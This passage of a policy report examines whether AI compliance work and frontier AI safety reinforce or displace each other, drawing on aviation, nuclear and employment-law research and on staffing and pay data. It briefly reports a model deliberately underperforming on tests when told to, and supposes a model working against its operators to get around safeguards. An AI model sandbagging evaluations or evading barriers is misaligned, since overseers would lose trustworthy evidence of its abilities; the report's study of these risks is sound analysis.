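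### Lessons from older industries

Many people who hold this view write standards or study risk management, and draw on industries that already handle serious hazards. Kierans and colleagues group them by how much they trust the comparison with those industries. Some think existing control structures need only minor adjustment for frontier AI, a position Kierans and colleagues associate with NIST's risk framework and the ISO standard on AI management. Others have applied hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices to machine learning, and found that it works if developers also keep monitoring after release. A third group, which includes Kierans and colleagues, would choose a different tool for each kind of harm.

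Kasirzadeh calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity all build in backups, monitor continuously and revise their rules as evidence comes in. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts aviation and nuclear practice for frontier developers and calls for most of the risk work to be done before the final training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rebuilding frontier safety cases on established assurance practice.

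Aviation is the clearest model of documentation and outside checking. Its software standard requires records that let an inspector trace the software throughout its life. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the US regulator also requires that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which indicate what a model could do but not how likely anyone is to be harmed by it.

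Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear officials and companies practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with procedure. An organisation can therefore have the owners, forms and committees that the institution-building argument relies on and still miss the danger.

Cybersecurity has a shared system for reporting flaws and coordinating repairs. Kierans and colleagues think it largely suits high-risk applications such as medical diagnosis or hiring. It works less well for a general-purpose model that has learned to help with cyberattacks, because the developer cannot remove that ability without retraining the model. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the model keeps the ability.

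Most of these comparisons are with safety engineering, but many compliance staff came from privacy work, which is a different profession. An aviation engineer knows how to trace a crash back through a chain of component failures, while a privacy officer who has added questions about AI to an impact assessment may never have done anything similar. Aviation's success is therefore a better argument for frontier developers to hire safety engineers than for banks to expand their compliance departments. Compliance staff might learn some of the engineers' methods from standards, but Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and were meant for narrower systems.

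### Which parts carry over

Ziosi and colleagues offer the best available test of what carries over from compliance to frontier safety. They labelled the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, by type. Of the 39 problems, just under half conflict with or challenge established risk management. About a third are failures to carry out broadly agreed practices, and most of the rest reflect a lack of scientific consensus. These proportions are only a rough guide because the problems were chosen as illustrations. The paper also has no separate section on record-keeping, reporting and review, which probably makes compliance look less useful than it is.

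The problems with documentation and incident reporting are both failures of practice. Developers publish documents on their models, but the content varies and the sections on limitations and evaluation are often empty. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, use incompatible formats and have no common definition of an incident. Few reported incidents lead to any visible response. Compliance staff have relevant experience because they regularly decide what counts as a reportable event, who must be told and who has to fix it.

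Corporate accountability practices are also useful for frontier safety. Frontier developers often use their newest models internally before anyone outside has access, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that formal controls on such use may be largely absent. A bank's rule that every system needs an approved purpose and a named owner would help with this problem. Records of who made each decision also matter after an accident. Kierans and colleagues report that when medical AI contributes to harm, courts struggle to tell a doctor's mistake from a fault in the system, even though the doctor was supervising it.

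But good records do not guarantee good judgement. Barrett and colleagues worry that safety documents no longer prove that anyone understands the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent document by itself. They suggest that whoever approves a deployment should have to explain the safety argument, predict how the system will behave and say what they do not understand. They have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

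Finding dangerous capabilities needs different skills from validating a bank's loan tool. An evaluator of a frontier model tries to find the most it can do, and can miss an ability by allowing too few attempts or providing worse tools than a later user will have. Judging whether a model is deceptive is even further from compliance work. A compliance auditor can confirm that a test took place, that staff recorded the result correctly and that the right person signed it off, but all of that could be true even if the model deliberately underperformed, as Astra was able to do when testers told it to.

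### Harms without a track record

A broader objection is that compliance procedures depend on frequent, measurable harm, while a frontier developer has no past catastrophes to learn from. Even a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If a system has run for 1,000 days without disaster, and each day carries the same independent risk, that record is still compatible with a daily risk of about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That daily risk would mean roughly a two-in-three chance of disaster within a year. For frontier AI, a clean record is even weaker evidence because the models keep changing.

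Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections became today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. This is true, but the aviation industry could still learn from even its worst crash, whereas the AI industry might not be able to learn from a large enough catastrophe.

A better reply is that a rare disaster is usually made up of more common steps, which people can study separately. Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of a meltdown without waiting for one, by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar method for AI. Researchers choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang using AI to write malware and convincing emails for a ransomware attack. They break it into steps, estimate how each would go without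 AI, use test results to judge how much AI changes it, and combine the estimates. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk.

Compliance can help frontier safety by supplying data. Kasirzadeh wants a confidential database of near misses in AI, like the one in aviation. OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face break-in show how such a database might be useful, because they let the company study a dangerous tendency using an event far short of a catastrophe.

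The method works best for harms such as cyberattacks, where past human attempts provide a baseline. Loss of control has no relevant historical data, and researchers cannot break a scenario into steps if nobody has imagined it. Deception causes a further problem, because the steps may no longer be independent. Unlike the pumps and valves in a reactor, a model working against its operators might look for a way around the next barrier, and multiplying separate failure rates would then greatly understate the overall risk.

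## The view that one kind of work displaces the other

The institution-building argument depends on compliance adding to the total work on AI risk. The third view is that one kind of work grows at the other's expense. Compliance might take up the budgets and political energy that frontier safety needs, or fear of catastrophe might draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Well-known advocates have made the argument about fear of catastrophe, but the case that compliance displaces frontier safety rests largely on research into older laws.

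### When a growing total hides a loss

Suppose all work on AI risk, measured in money or staff time, totals R, and compliance takes a share s. Frontier safety then gets (1 − s)R. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Total effort (R) | Compliance share (s) | Compliance effort | Frontier effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Growth with a small shift | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60 |
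| Growth with a large shift | 150 | 70% | 105 | 45 |

If compliance and frontier safety each start with 50 units of work and the total grows from 100 to 150, frontier safety gains 10 units when compliance's share rises to 60% and loses 5 when it rises to 70%. Frontier safety shrinks only if compliance's share exceeds two-thirds. A fall in frontier safety's share is therefore not enough to show that the amount of frontier safety work has fallen.

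A rise in frontier effort doesn't rule out displacement either, because frontier safety might otherwise have received even more. If a company would have had 150 units anyway and split them evenly, frontier safety would have received 75, so the shift to a 60% compliance share left it with 15 fewer units. But if the company spent an extra 40 units on compliance only because of a new law, frontier safety lost nothing, even though the company's accounts would look the same.

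A bank's spending on AI compliance probably doesn't displace frontier safety work. Displacement is more plausible inside a frontier developer, where the same lawyers, engineers and managers may have to do both, and in a legislature, which has limited time to debate AI.

### Paperwork as proof

Compliance could also weaken frontier safety without taking any of its funding. If policies and committees persuade legislators that companies have AI under control, legislators may see no need for further rules. The best evidence that paperwork can have this effect comes from US employment law.

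After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers set up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Edelman (2016) argues in *Working Law* that the law was so broad and ambiguous that managers largely decided what it meant in practice. Many of their policies were symbolic and left old patterns of discrimination in place. Lawyers and judges then began to treat the policies as signs of fair treatment. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, because the law takes some of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

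Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little clout, or when the case depended on something the judge could not observe, such as the employer's intent.

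*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up study, investigated whether this deference affected who won. Trained law students recorded how judges in the same opinions treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. They counted deference only if a judge accepted a structure without examining whether it worked, or accepted it despite strong evidence that it did not. In one case, the employer's procedure required a woman to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, whom she was accusing. The court acknowledged the defect but still counted the procedure in the employer's favour.

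Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred in this way, even after the researchers allowed for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the employee's characteristics. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees. However, the association probably overstates how many cases deference decided, because a judge who has already decided for the employer has a reason to cite its policies approvingly.

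Some of these structures worked. Krieger and colleagues cite research that found agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management. Companies had to answer for those goals, while diversity training carried no such obligation and had little effect.

The finding about unobservable facts should worry people in frontier safety because a regulator cannot directly see whether a model is hiding an ability, just as a judge cannot see an employer's intent. If regulators behave like the judges in these studies, they may rely most on a developer's procedures where those procedures are hardest to check.

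### Symbolic compliance in AI

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies the theory to companies' AI ethics work. Where rules lack specific requirements, people inside companies are the first to decide what compliance means, and regulators may later accept the companies' structures as proof of compliance. The paper concludes that AI policy is already subject to this process.

The evidence from companies is mixed. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Organisations in finance, healthcare and human resources often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. But studies published after 2023 describe more established testing, and some describe teams that look for bias before they build anything. Deng and colleagues think symbolic compliance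 "may already be emerging" in AI, though this is more a warning than a measured result. About two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Very few looked at generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers because findings from older kinds of AI may not apply there.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners rated legal requirements by the work they demanded and the good they did. The practitioners rated requirements that help users or developers, such as human oversight and performance monitoring, as high-impact. They considered technical documentation and formal risk management, which mainly serve auditors and regulators, low-impact despite the considerable effort they take. If the practitioners are right, companies could move some of that effort to more useful work. But developers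 are not the best judges of such documents, because they exist partly to let outsiders find developers' mistakes.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulatory pressure expands visible governance structures without a matching gain in actual control. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

### A model of the visible minimum

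In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model to explain how good paperwork and poor safety can coexist. An AI vendor chooses how open its system will be to checking and how much to spend on reducing harm. A deployer buys the system only if it meets a minimum level of openness, then decides how closely to monitor it. Once the deployer has built the system into its work, changing vendors is expensive. Evidence of a problem then gives the deployer little leverage, so it monitors less. The vendor faces less risk of a penalty, so it does less to prevent harm.

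The vendor's effort to reduce harm equals (λF/k) × (H + Δ), capped at the level where no risk remains. λF is the scale of the penalty, and k reflects how quickly the cost of reducing harm rises. H is the vendor's exposure to evidence from its own disclosures and the deployer's monitoring, and Δ is its exposure to independent audits. The vendor is only as open as required, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance if the vendor also does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

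In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, it falls to 37%. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the risk from any real system.

The model shows why compliance may not be enough, but it does not support the claim that compliance displaces safety work. The vendor has no fixed budget, so money spent on openness does not reduce the money available for preventing harm. Raising the required openness in the example from 0.2 to 0.4, while keeping switching costs high, would reduce the chance of harm from 37% to about 25%, because better evidence makes a penalty more likely. Stricter paperwork would increase the chance of harm only if the vendor had a limited budget or the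 regulator stopped investigating once it saw that the paperwork was in order.

Burnat and Davidson also consider liability for actual harm, which gives the vendor a reason to act even if nobody can inspect its system. Liability works better for an unfair loan tool than for a catastrophe, because a large enough disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

### Reassurance from frontier developers

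Frontier safety work can also produce misleading evidence of progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on AI safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models, and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability and training compute. A developer could therefore make its model more capable and present the result as a safety improvement, which the paper calls safetywashing. It recommends that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can measure separately from general ability. The results describe the models and benchmarks of the time, and many newer tests have appeared since. The displacement here would come from capabilities research being presented as safety work, not from corporate compliance.

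Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a related criticism of published frontier safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions up to March 2025. MIRI is known for its warnings about human extinction from AI, but they write for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole.

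They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first task, with little on the second and almost nothing on the third. None of the five specified how much remaining risk was acceptable or how to estimate the total. Several treated a model's test results as the upper limit of its abilities. Anthropic had also removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and it had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough.

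Collman, Rogero and Brewer believe that anyone who built superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster. Their criticism does not depend on that belief, since someone who thought the risk was tiny could still ask a developer to state its estimate. They argue that an estimate is useful even if it is a guess, because engineers in mature industries publish such guesses and revise them, and nobody can criticise an unstated estimate. Some of the details are now out of date, as Anthropic has since made estimates of overall risk part of its policy and OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026.

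If this criticism is right, a document about catastrophic risk could falsely reassure legislators just as easily as a bias audit could. Cutting back on compliance would not correct false assurance that comes from frontier safety itself.

### The case that talk of extinction hides present harms

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. It cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four rejected the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" (statement quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

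The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the same institute, developed the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In their view, companies use talk of extinction to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios while offering only toothless voluntary commitments. Bender still holds this view. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting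 with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing company warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Bender and her colleagues think that talk of powerful machine minds, besides taking up limited attention, shifts responsibility from companies to hypothetical machines and makes the companies' products look more impressive. Roytburg and Miller describe the outcome critics fear as "deferred justice", in which marginalised people wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with speculative risks. The practitioners on Casovan's panel in Brussels expressed a milder form of the same worry.

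People disagree partly about the risks themselves. Whether someone sees a shift in attention toward extinction from AI as wasteful or sensible depends on how likely they think extinction is, and evidence about displacement cannot settle that. The claim that severe dangers are imaginary has become weaker, at least in cybersecurity, because OpenAI's Astra found and used unknown flaws in widely used software. This does not establish a risk of extinction, but it does show that regulators who study cyberattacks by AI are studying a real danger.

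### What news headlines do to public concern

Researchers can test whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

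The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

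In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them, but they thought the two would be about equally serious if they occurred. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.18 points.

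One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, a few headlines are unlikely to distract people much from immediate harms, though a small effect remains possible.

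The method makes it difficult to extend the result to budgets or laws. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, but money or committee time spent on bioweapons cannot also be spent on hiring software. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of news coverage and lobbying, and the participants were members of the public, not legislators. Hoes is also cautious, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

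*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but they measured only what people said they were concerned about. The essay's general point is still reasonable, since someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI may well become more alert to others.

### Money and political time

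*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assessed each premise of the distraction argument and concluded that the argument was largely unsupported. It found no sign that policymakers or the public were ignoring present harms. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and organisations working on it were still receiving funding.

Some grants from that period fit this account. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, with no timetable. These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but they do not show what the groups would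 have received without the talk of extinction. Grants agreed in 2023 may also reflect priorities that foundations had set earlier.

News coverage also gives little support to the idea that attention to catastrophic risk has crowded out other concerns. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focused more than researchers did on tangible social effects, such as misinformation, misuse, and economic and environmental harm. However, misuse can include catastrophic attacks, so these categories do not cleanly separate catastrophic risk from other harms.

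Governments took up existential risk in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday", notes that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. At the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and the other with democracy, civil rights and fairness. This is the clearest sign of displacement in the political record, but a single summit is weak evidence. The summit's organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Nobody seems to have measured how much time legislators spend on each kind of risk.

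There is even less evidence that compliance displaces frontier safety work, and no published study appears to have tested this directly. Edelman found that judges can mistake procedures for results, but those judges were not choosing between two kinds of safety work. Researchers could test for displacement by tracking how many hours evaluators and engineers at several frontier developers spent on each kind of work before and after a new compliance law took effect. They would need a comparison group that the law did not cover, because frontier budgets could be rising or falling for other reasons.

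### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Displacement is harder to detect from staffing than the other two views, because a company may close an ethics or safety team for unrelated reasons. If the two fields are separate, few people should move between them, and compliance courses should cover little about dangerous capabilities. If compliance builds what frontier safety needs, some compliance staff should move into frontier jobs with training they can use there.

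Standards and laws provide another test of this view. A standard that requires only an orderly process may give false assurance about a frontier model, but one that also requires evidence of safety could be useful to both fields. For laws, the test is whether legislators put duties on deployers and frontier developers in the same act, pass them separately, or give up one set to get the other.

The institution-building view also depends on auditors being able to do more at a frontier developer than confirm that its records are complete. Companies that both develop and deploy AI should offer the most direct evidence, because the same managers allocate resources to both kinds of work. The relevant facts are whether the two teams share tests and incident reports, whether they compete for the same engineers, and which team gets them when there are too few for both.

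## Who does the work: jobs, teams and headcounts

The two kinds of work mostly employ different people. Companies tend to give AI compliance to existing staff, often privacy officers and lawyers, while frontier developers recruit machine-learning researchers, security specialists and weapons experts for safety work. Estimates of how many people do either job are rough, and the most detailed compliance survey is more than two years old.

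### Compliance as an added duty

That survey supplied most of the data for *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP and Credo AI. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered the survey in spring 2024, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% at organisations that already used AI and 30% at those that did not yet use it.

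Half of the AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. When asked which departments would take on more AI governance work, 57% of respondents named privacy, 55% legal and compliance, 53% security and 52% information technology.

The evidence of a skills shortage is less clear. The share of respondents who had trouble finding qualified AI professionals is 23.5% in the report's summary but 31% in its chart. More respondents said that people inside the organisation did not understand AI (49%) or its compliance obligations (also 49%), which employers can partly address by training existing staff.

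Only 10 of 671 respondents thought their organisation would need no more AI governance staff over the following year. The average expected need was 9.8 people, although 78% of respondents gave a figure between one and ten, and a few very large employers raised the average. Yet only 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Most of the extra people would have to come from other departments, or the work would be delayed. Delay is quite plausible, because 64% of respondents considered their AI governance budget too small.

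The survey is therefore hard to turn into a number of jobs. At Mastercard, AI governance means a central team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. At a smaller company it may mean one privacy lawyer who reviews an AI purchase every few weeks, and both companies would count towards the 77%.

### Whom a privacy association's survey reaches

The IAPP's surveys mostly reach people who already have ties to the association. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) draws on answers about pay from more than 1,600 people, at least 77% of whom held an IAPP certificate. The 2024 survey was separate but probably reached similar people.

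Sampling bias affects the finding that half of AI governance staff work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Suppose half of companies put privacy lawyers in charge of AI governance and the other half chose engineers. If the survey were three times as likely to reach someone at the first kind of company, three-quarters of the answers would describe programmes run by privacy lawyers. A larger survey with the same bias would have a smaller margin of error but would still overestimate the lawyers' share.

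The 77% figure is probably also too high, because the respondents' employers were unusually large. Organisations with annual revenue under $100 million made up 20% of the sample, 15% of the organisations working on AI governance and 39% of those that were not. These shares imply that about 56% of the smaller organisations were working on it, compared with about 82% of the larger ones. Most companies are small, and many have no privacy specialist to answer such a survey.

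The bias matters less for questions about privacy staff themselves, such as whether AI is becoming part of their job, because they are the right people to ask.

### What changed by 2026

More recent evidence describes the kinds of work better than the number of workers. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduces a classification of AI governance jobs that the IAPP published in September 2026. From January to July 2026, the IAPP collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, from several regions and industries. It combined them with its own surveys from 2023 to 2026 and research by other bodies, then sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It described the jobs using a template from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had already classified cybersecurity jobs. The IAPP found that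 many of the jobs overlap, so product, legal, engineering and policy staff may duplicate each other's work.

None of the eight types is specific to dangerous capabilities or loss of control, though an evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen might fit under "technical", "risk" or "assurance". The framework probably underrepresents these jobs, because the IAPP only included profiles that used "AI governance" or a similar term, and a frontier developer advertising for a threat modeller has no particular reason to use one. The framework describes well what employers call AI governance, but selecting profiles this way makes it a poor test of whether frontier safety is a separate profession.

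The privacy departments that took on much of the AI work appear to be shrinking. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026*. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of the respondents expected their budget to fall over the next 12 months, and 22% expected it to rise. Technical skills were the most common gap, and 47% said their technical privacy teams were understaffed.

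A drop from eight to five is large, but ISACA compared two groups of respondents rather than tracking the same companies, so a different mix of employers could account for part of it. Some companies may also have moved privacy staff into a new AI team, which would shrink the privacy team without cutting jobs. The expected budget cuts suggest that such moves don't explain the whole drop.

The IAPP's 2026 research also suggests that budgets are under pressure. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) draws on a poll of nearly 600 digital governance professionals, who each chose their top three risks from a list of 23. Insufficient budgets and outdated processes were among the ten most common choices. LaLonde and Jones add that organisations are giving governance and compliance lower priority, which they suspect is partly for fear of falling behind competitors.

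These findings are some evidence against the view that compliance builds what frontier safety needs. If companies are giving AI duties to shrinking privacy teams, they may be spreading the same expertise more thinly. The two surveys do not establish this for AI governance as a whole, since a bank could be cutting its privacy office while adding people who validate AI models.

### Counting frontier safety staff

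*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on online forums used by many people in the field, is the most useful recent count of people in frontier safety. It estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, with 600 doing technical work and 500 doing non-technical work, such as policy. The same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

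*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists every AI safety organisation known to its author, estimates the staff of each and adds up the results, so it would miss any organisation the author had never heard of. This method works fairly well for a small charity that does only safety work, but badly for a large company, where the author had to infer some team sizes from published research. The paper estimates that 30 people work on safety at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers questioned how low some of the company figures were, and the author accepted that the count could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

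EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports a higher estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, of "several thousand" people working on major AI risks, including researchers at universities and large developers. The gap between 1,100 and several thousand comes largely from differences in who is counted, so it does not show that the field grew.

A third count covers only four frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) argued that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary by the news site Mentat, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among the four companies' more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The numbers differed widely between companies,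 with about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the column did not define "safety". A count could include or exclude alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, user moderation and policy work, which are all different jobs.

OpenAI's safety headcount shows how much the definition matters. One source lists 15 safety staff in 2025, and another lists about 200 in early 2026. The company did hire during that time, but the gap is much more likely to reflect different definitions than a thirteenfold increase. The lower figure is close to another narrow count from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, which reports that 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 safety researchers left in 2024, leaving about 16. The two low figures may come from the same information, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

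Even with these errors, compliance almost certainly involves more people than frontier safety. If the 671 respondents to the IAPP survey each spoke for a different organisation, their average need of 9.8 people implies about 6,600 people at those organisations alone, six times the 1,100 in the 2025 estimate for frontier safety. *AI governance professionals* (Casovan, Brown and Ibeji) also mentions that the IAPP has sold more than 10,000 AI governance training courses. But many of the people in the compliance count would spend only a few hours a week on AI, and a course sale doesn't show that the buyer has a job in the field. The gap would be much smaller in full-time equivalents, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

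Frontier safety grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, while companies were preparing for the EU AI Act and the IAPP's members were taking on AI work. This also counts against a simple version of displacement, in which compliance shrinks the other field. Frontier safety might have grown even faster without compliance, but there is no obvious sign of it in these numbers. Non-technical frontier safety work increased fivefold while technical work doubled. This makes the compliance and frontier safety workforces slightly more alike, since people who write policy for a frontier developer need some of the same skills as people who write it for a bank.

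Mentat mentions reports that OpenAI planned to almost double its headcount in 2026. If it did, safety's share of the workforce could fall even if the number of safety staff grew. Research and sales are the most likely to compete with safety for the new posts. Epoch AI, a research group, studied job advertisements and found that sales-related work had risen to 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to staff numbers, since one may lead to several hires or none, but both percentages are far higher than any plausible share for legal and compliance staff.

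### Skills and pay

The IAPP and Credo AI say an AI governance professional should understand AI, have experience of governance, risk and compliance, and be able to turn legislation into policies that staff can follow. Frontier developers advertise for quite different knowledge. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* describes an Anthropic job designing and monitoring the rules on how its models respond to questions about chemical weapons and explosives. The job also involves responding in real time to signs that a user is becoming dangerous. OpenAI was looking for researchers and a threat modeller to identify and forecast catastrophic risks from its models.

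Pay also differs. The table compares the median pay that Kanthasamy and Jones found in 2025 with the pay for a job at OpenAI that Axios' *Help wanted* reported in July 2026.

| Work | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Both privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |
| Legal and compliance roles in the technology sector | $205,000 |
| Technical AI governance roles in the technology sector | $221,000 |
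| OpenAI researcher on biological and chemical risks (advertised base salary) | $295,000–$445,000 |

The bottom of OpenAI's pay range is nearly twice the median for people who work only on AI governance, but only a third higher than the median for technical AI governance staff at technology companies. Much of the difference seems to come from industry and technical skill, and less from whether the job concerns bias or bioweapons. The comparison is rough because one advertisement from one of the world's richest start-ups is weak evidence of pay at a small safety charity, and the IAPP's respondents work in more than 60 countries, some of which have much lower salaries than California.

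Given these differences, banks and frontier developers probably seldom compete for the same candidates. A privacy lawyer would rarely be a serious applicant for the chemical weapons job, and a chemist qualified for it would have little reason to apply to run a bank's AI inventory.

Security specialists are the main exception. Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is central to frontier evaluation, and the IAPP and Credo AI expect AI governance to need more of it. Two companies in their report already use it. Kroll, a financial and risk advisory firm, includes red-teaming and offensive security specialists in its AI governance group. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, lets any employee join a "Purple Team" that attacks its AI tools and suggests defences before release. Someone who learned to attack a customer service chatbot at TELUS would still have a lot to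 learn before testing a model like Astra, but would start much closer to the job than a privacy officer would.

Experience may be another obstacle for people who want to move. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a personal project that takes openings directly from AI safety organisations' hiring systems, covers 69 roles. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. A four-year minimum would hardly exclude a senior compliance officer, though employers might not count years spent on privacy assessments as relevant.

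No good data exist on how many people have moved between the fields, and even a count would be hard to interpret because the same move could support two of the three views. Suppose a bank trains a security engineer to test its AI systems, and a frontier developer then hires the engineer at twice the salary. Compliance has trained someone for frontier safety, as the institution-building view predicts, but frontier safety has also taken someone who was protecting loan applicants. Which description fits better depends on whether the bank managed to replace the engineer.

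### When companies close a team

Companies have closed or merged both responsible-AI teams and frontier safety teams. In March 2023, during wider layoffs, Microsoft dismissed the remaining members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI and others to AI infrastructure.

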